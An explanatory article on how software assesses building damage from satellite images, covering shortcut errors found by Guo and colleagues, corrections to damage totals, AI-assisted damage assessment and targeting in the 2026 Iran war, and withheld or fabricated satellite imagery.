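The software first aligns the two images, because a satellite rarely photographs a place twice from the same angle. *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery* (Guo, Wan and colleagues, 2026) uses an image of İslahiye, a Turkish town hit by the earthquakes of February 2023. In the image, some buildings appeared up to 5 metres from their mapped outlines. Without a correction, a model would have compared a roof in the first image with the street beside it in the second.

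Next, the software finds the buildings in the earlier image or on an existing map, since a collapsed building may no longer have an outline. A neural network then compares the two images and gives each building a probability for each level of damage. Many networks score single pixels, so the software averages the scores within each building's outline and picks the most probable level. Finally, it counts the buildings at each level.

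Optical images show colour, shadow and texture. In commercial images with pixels about half a metre wide, a collapsed roof changes hundreds of pixels, while a bomb's entry hole one metre across covers about four. The floors below may be wrecked, but an image from directly overhead shows only the roof. Photographs taken at a slant help because they also show the walls.

Radar works at night and through cloud. Analysts compare the strength of the echoes from two passes and their coherence, which measures how closely the fine pattern of the radar waves matches. Rubble scatters the waves differently from an intact building, but rebuilding, parked vehicles and wet ground can also change the echoes. Radar also cannot show damage inside a building.

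The damage levels are partly a matter of judgement. Cioppa and colleagues note that one common scale includes "possibly damaged", which describes the analyst's uncertainty rather than the building's condition. Some researchers count buildings with this label as intact, which is defensible but lowers the reported damage without any change in the evidence.

### Benchmark scores and isolated damage

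*xBD* (2019) introduced the standard test collection of the same name, which contains more than 800,000 building outlines. Its images show earthquakes, tsunamis, floods, wildfires, volcanic eruptions and wind storms, but no wars. People labelled each building as undamaged, slightly damaged, badly damaged or destroyed.

The xView2 contest of 2019 used these images. Its score, as *xFBD* (2022) describes it, gave 30% of the weight to finding buildings and 70% to judging damage. Both parts used F1, which combines precision, the share of flagged cases that are correct, with the hit rate:

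F1 = 2 × precision × hit rate / (precision + hit rate)

The test images came from disasters that were also in the training data, according to *A simple, strong baseline for building damage detection on the xBD dataset* (2024). A high score is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would do in a new place.

Guo and colleagues tested nine models, including the contest winner, on xBD. Their F1 scores, averaged over the four damage levels, were between 0.79 and 0.82. The models gave the right damage level about 95% of the time when at least three-quarters of a building's neighbours had the same level. But they missed a third to a half of damaged buildings when fewer than a quarter of the neighbours were damaged. The contest winner had the highest F1 of the nine but came fifth on buildings that differed from their surroundings.

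To find out why, Guo and colleagues tested seven of the models on images in which buildings had been cut out and pasted into other neighbourhoods, with the buildings' own pixels unaltered. The models classified 73–87% of intact buildings as damaged when these were placed among badly damaged ones, and detected only 11–23% of damaged buildings placed among intact ones. When the researchers removed a building and left its damaged surroundings, the models reported damage at 56–89% of the empty sites. These figures exclude floods, where the water around a house is part of the definition of damage.

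Damage to neighbouring buildings is legitimate evidence, since a house in a flattened street is more likely to be damaged. The models make errors by giving that evidence more weight than the building's own appearance.

Reliance on neighbouring buildings only partly explains why networks miss isolated destroyed buildings. Guo and colleagues also trained a network on images that showed almost nothing around each building. It still missed 38–46% of isolated destroyed buildings, six to seven times its miss rate for destroyed buildings in destroyed areas. Isolated destruction was rare in the training data and may also look different, for example because there is less debris.

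The proposed remedy adds two networks to an existing model, one that processes only the building and one trained on buildings with swapped surroundings, and multiplies the three sets of probabilities. Its main benefit is fewer false reports of damage. The share of moved intact buildings called damaged fell to 27–44%, while the average detection rate for real isolated damage across the nine models rose only from about 61% to 62%.

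### New places, sensors and weapons

The table compares scores from three of the tests Guo and colleagues ran before adding the remedy. The xBD test has four damage levels and the others have three, so the scores are only roughly comparable.

| Test | Average F1 | Isolated damaged buildings found | Right level when most neighbours' levels differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| xBD: optical images, familiar disasters (nine models) | 0.79–0.82 | 50–68% | 38–47% |
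| BRIGHT: optical before, radar after (five models) | 0.74–0.79 | 8–12% | 8–14% |
| İslahiye: optical images, unfamiliar earthquake (three models) | 0.35–0.48 | Not reported | 0–15% |

The models' drop in performance in İslahiye is an example of distribution shift. One model found 1% of the destroyed buildings, and the other two found 31% and 32%. A program that labelled every building in the town intact would have been right about 93% of the time, with an average F1 of 0.32. The worst model's average F1 was 0.35, only slightly higher. With the remedy, the models found 32–42% of the destroyed buildings.

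Snow caused the opposite error on the edge of the town. One model flagged 11 of 38 intact buildings as damaged, apparently because the ground around them had turned white. The remedy reduced these false alarms to two.

Guo and colleagues think the models in the radar test had trouble with isolated damage because a single damaged building leaves only a weak signal in radar. Unfamiliarity with the sensor does not explain the trouble, since the models had been trained on radar images.

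These results suggest that software may be poor at judging damage from precision strikes. In the xBD disasters other than floods, only 10% of damaged buildings stood among mostly intact ones. In İslahiye the figure was 43%, and Guo and colleagues expect isolated damage to be typical in war. They have not yet run their tests on war damage, so it is unknown how much performance would drop for a new kind of weapon. The drop probably depends on the weapon, because a large blast that flattens a block resembles an earthquake more than a penetrating bomb does.

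Training a model on war damage requires labelled examples, which are scarce. Sumyk, Kosovan and Voitsitska (2026), in *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Satellite-Based Analysis of Battle-Damaged Agricultural Fields in Ukraine*, used generative models to make extra training images of bombed and unbombed fields. They tested the resulting classifiers only on real images.

Researchers have nevertheless mapped war damage over large areas. Guo and colleagues cite national maps of Ukraine made from repeated radar images by Europe's Sentinel-1 satellites. *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) describes a tool, developed in 2023, that combines European Space Agency images with sharper American commercial ones to map damage in Gaza. *Масштабные разрушения по всему Ирану* (haqqin.az) reports that an Oregon State University team found concentrations of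 damage in Tehran and Shiraz in the 2026 war, and more than 40 damaged structures in Bandar Abbas. Such maps are good at showing which districts suffered most, but they are weaker evidence about any one building, especially in Iran, where the strikes were spread across the country.

Vision-language models, a newer option, answer questions about an image in words. DisasterM3 is a dataset for training and testing them, but Guo and colleagues leave the neighbourhood test of these models to future work. If a model inferred that a roof had collapsed from the rubble next door, its fluent description of the collapse would be no better evidence than a damage score.

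### Correcting a wrong total

Suppose that 500 of a city's 10,000 buildings are destroyed. A classifier finds 80% of them, or 400, and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,500, or 475. It labels 94% of all buildings correctly, but it flags 875 as destroyed, 75% more than the true number, and only 46% of those it flags are destroyed.

The classifier overcounts destroyed buildings when damage is light and undercounts them when it is heavy. If 5,000 buildings were destroyed, it would report 4,250, which is 15% too few. Its total would be correct only if 20% of the city's buildings were destroyed, because its false reports and misses would then cancel out. Its totals for the two cities would differ less than fivefold, although the actual destruction differs tenfold.

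If the hit rate h and the false-alarm rate f are known, the total for N buildings can be corrected:

destroyed = (flagged − f × N) / (h − f)

For the first city, this gives (875 − 500) / 0.75 = 500. But the correction is accurate only if the rates are right for that city. If snow raised the false-alarm rate to 8%, the classifier would flag 1,160 buildings, and a correction that still assumed 5% would give 880 instead of 500.

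Checking a random sample in the same city avoids this problem. Suppose inspectors visit 200 flagged buildings and find 91 destroyed, then visit 1,000 unflagged ones and find 11 destroyed. The estimate is:

875 × 91/200 + 9,125 × 11/1,000 ≈ 498

The 95% range is roughly 420 to 575. The inspections have to include unflagged buildings, because checking only the flagged ones would leave out everything the software missed and give about 398. The software still helps, since the range would have been about 50% wider if the inspectors had visited 1,200 buildings at random without it.

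The sample corrects the total but does not show which of the other flagged buildings are intact. It works only if the inspectors have better evidence than the overhead images the software used.

### Damage assessment in the 2026 Iran war

Public accounts agree that American forces used AI to assess damage in Iran. The main system was Palantir's Maven, which combines data from many sources for choosing targets and planning strikes. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* lists post-strike assessment among the tasks Maven's tools support. The Decoder's *U.S. Military strikes 3,000 targets in Iran with AI support*, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, describes software that combines images, radar and heat signatures to produce a list of possible conclusions about a strike.

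Damage assessments help to set the next targets. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that Maven can review damage reports after an attack and automatically produce new target lists within minutes. Officers are supposed to review every target before a strike, but RUSI considers the degree of human oversight in Iran unclear. None of the three accounts gives an error rate for the damage assessments or the number of repeat strikes that relied on them.

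The case for using software is strong when the alternative is no assessment. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days. In the 1991 Gulf War, analysts assessed fewer than half of a much shorter list of strategic targets. The Decoder reports that people can examine at most 4% of the intelligence material typically collected.

But errors accumulate once the output is used to choose the next targets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that aircraft hit 1,000 targets and destroy 700. The software recognises 90% of the destroyed targets and wrongly labels 20% of the 300 working ones as destroyed. The next target list then contains 240 working targets and 70 wrecks, and omits 60 working targets. If every later strike and assessment has the same success rates, the list soon contains no working targets, although about 79 of the original 1,000 still work.

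If the software mistakes a wreck for a working target for a lasting reason, such as an intact-looking roof, the wreck will return to every target list. The software could make the opposite error with a working launcher in a cratered base, since more craters around the launcher would make a model like those Guo and colleagues tested more likely to classify it as destroyed. Officers could limit both errors by regularly checking a random sample of the targets the software has removed from the list, as well as those it has kept.

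Damage assessment also cannot show that a target was the wrong one. On the first day of the war, a strike on a school in Minab killed more than 170 people, most of them children. Central Command's preliminary assessment, according to Klare, was that American maps still showed the school as part of a military base. Software that measured only the destruction would have recorded the strike as a success. Klare considers AI's role in choosing the target unclear, and officials told The New York Times that human error was the likelier cause.

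Anthropic's Claude had been part of Maven since late 2024, but by May 2026 the Pentagon had barred Anthropic and recruited other companies, including OpenAI, to take over its role. An error rate measured with one model might not hold for its replacement.

### Withheld and fabricated images

Outsiders can check official damage claims only if they can get images. *Satellite companies are restricting Gaza images* (Tani, 2023) reported that Planet Labs had blocked or delayed pictures of Gaza. The limits in 2026 covered a much larger area. Planet delayed images of the Middle East by four days and then by two weeks, according to TRT World's *Satellite firms reportedly restrict access to Middle East imagery*. In early April it began withholding them indefinitely, including those taken since March 9. In an email to customers, quoted in KIOS's *Nations tried to impose a digital fog of war in Iran*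 (2026), Planet cited a US government request to all satellite imagery providers. Vantor, another American company, attributed its restrictions to its own policies.

Officials feared that Iran was using commercial satellite images to find American troops. Kevin O'Connell, a former head of the US Office of Space Commerce, doubts that restricting access to them helped. He says in Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) that Chinese and other competitors quickly offered pictures of the same places. That weakens the security argument, although a delay or a higher price might still have hindered Iran. The restrictions more clearly harmed independent checking, because images from early in the war had shown more damage to American bases than the administration had acknowledged.

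Planet later released about 250,000 images covering nearly 800 Iranian military sites. Israel National News' *Satellite photos show scope of damage to Iran* reports that BBC analysts found heavy damage to at least 60 facilities at one air base. Jeremy Binnie of the defence publisher Janes said the visible damage was consistent with American and Israeli accounts of a broad campaign. So the restrictions had also delayed evidence that partly supported the official claims.

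TheWrap's *Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War* reports that Planet released some images case by case while it withheld the archive. These images can prove that a particular building was hit, but they cannot be used to correct a citywide count because they are not a random sample.

Europe's free Sentinel images remained available, with a delay. LB.ua's *ЄС затримує оприлюднення супутникових знімків Близького Сходу через війну* (2026) reports that on July 13 EU foreign ministers approved a one-day delay for images of the Middle East after an American request. The investigative group Bellingcat found similar delays over Gaza and Israel dating back to March 28. Libnanews' *Satellite images* (2026) reports that the European Commission has confirmed restrictions without naming the places. For a damage map made weeks later, a one-day delay matters little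 compared with the images' resolution. Sentinel-2's sharpest pixels are 10 metres wide, so each covers as much ground as 400 half-metre pixels. Abdel-Ghani notes that without the commercial images it is harder to identify what a destroyed building was or which weapon hit it.

Fabricated images have appeared alongside real ones. Early in the war the Tehran Times, a newspaper aligned with the Iranian state, posted a before-and-after pair that supposedly showed a destroyed American radar in Qatar. Researchers found that the picture was an AI-altered 2025 Google Earth image of a base in Bahrain. The Straits Times' *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation* reports that the parked cars stood in identical positions in the original and the fake, but that millions of people had seen the fake. In November, Cedar News' *Un radar américain détruit par l'Iran?* (2026) described another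 AI-altered picture that supposedly showed a destroyed American radar but showed old damage.

A damage classifier offers little protection against such fakes because it classifies the damage in a picture without checking whether a satellite took it. Military analysts who receive images directly from their own satellites are less exposed than journalists who find images online. The most reliable check is another image of the same place from a known source. When pictures of a burning terminal at Niamey airport in Niger spread online, Vantor helped confirm that they were fake by checking its own satellite images.
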